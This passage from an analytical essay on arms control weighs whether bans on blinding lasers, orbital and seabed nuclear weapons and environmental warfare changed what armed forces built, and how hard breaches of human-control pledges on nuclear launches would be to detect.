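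The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban on blinding lasers, and the Pentagon at first resisted it. On 1 September 1995 the American defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Negotiators in Vienna adopted the protocol banning such weapons on 13 October, and the Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the same month. Perry's policy came first, so the protocol alone cannot explain the cancellation. The campaign and the approaching conference probably had more influence, since they forced the Pentagon to decide whether to defend such a weapon in public.

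The protocol forbids using or transferring these weapons, but not developing or owning them. It also does not cover lasers that dazzle temporarily, or those that blind someone by accident while being used for another purpose. Armed forces that later wanted to use lasers against people have mostly kept to the permitted uses. American troops in Iraq pointed dazzlers at drivers who did not stop at checkpoints. In 2018 the Pentagon complained that Chinese lasers had slightly injured two American airmen near Djibouti, which China denied.

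Of the four cases, this one is the best evidence that a ban can change what armed forces build, but another explanation is possible. An army that can legally shoot enemy soldiers gains little from blinding them, and it might fear that thousands of its own soldiers would come home blind.

### Seeing a breach

The four agreements are all legally binding, unlike the human-control pledges. They have little else in common when it comes to catching a violator.

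| Promise | Means of checking | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | None in the treaty | The launch, but not what is inside the satellite |
| No nuclear weapons on the seabed | Observation, and inspection if the parties agree | Large construction sites; probably not a few small weapons |
| No environmental warfare | Complaint to the Security Council | A flood or drought, but not always its cause |
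| No blinding lasers | None in the protocol | Eye injuries, though the designers' purpose is open to dispute |
| Human control of nuclear launches | None | Very little, unless someone leaks the procedures or the state announces a breach |

A breach of the human-control pledges would be harder to detect than a breach of any of the earlier bans. American intelligence tracked the Soviet test of 1984 but did not learn whether a person had sent the order. Outsiders have nothing in a command bunker to count, whereas they could roughly check for weapons in orbit by counting satellites. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, pointed out in 1963 that a hundred or more unexplained satellites would be a reason to worry.

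Legal force seems to have mattered less than one might expect. It did not prevent the Soviet orbital missile, and it may not prevent the launch of Sputnik-S. In SALT II, precise wording mattered at least as much. Still, three of the four bans began as non-binding promises: the 1963 UN resolution, the American renunciation of 1972 and Perry's 1995 policy. The human-control pledges could develop in the same way.

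### Why four cases cannot prove a rule

That last comparison also shows what is wrong with the sample, which includes only promises that became treaties. There may be dozens that never did, and the human-control pledges may be among them.

Selection also affects which treaties get made. In March 1969, *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)* urged Kissinger to pursue the seabed ban because it was the only item before the Geneva disarmament conference that "appears to be negotiable". It was negotiable largely because nobody had plans for the seabed. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* similarly describes the Outer Space Treaty as closing off "unattractive avenues for military competition". If governments mostly ban weapons they don't want, those weapons will usually stay unbuilt whether or not the bans have any effect.

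Separating the two would require comparing these weapons with others that states dropped without a ban. The few obvious examples had different outcomes. Both superpowers worked on nuclear-powered bombers in the 1950s and gave up, and nobody has gone back to them. The United States also cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, but Russia announced one of its own, Burevestnik, in 2018. A treaty might have prevented that, or Russia might have ignored the treaty.

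With only four cases, adding a fifth can change the conclusion. In 1899 the powers meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, at a time when hardly anyone could do it usefully. Aeroplanes were flying by the time they tried to renew the ban in 1907. France, Germany and Russia did not sign, and all three were bombing from the air within a decade.
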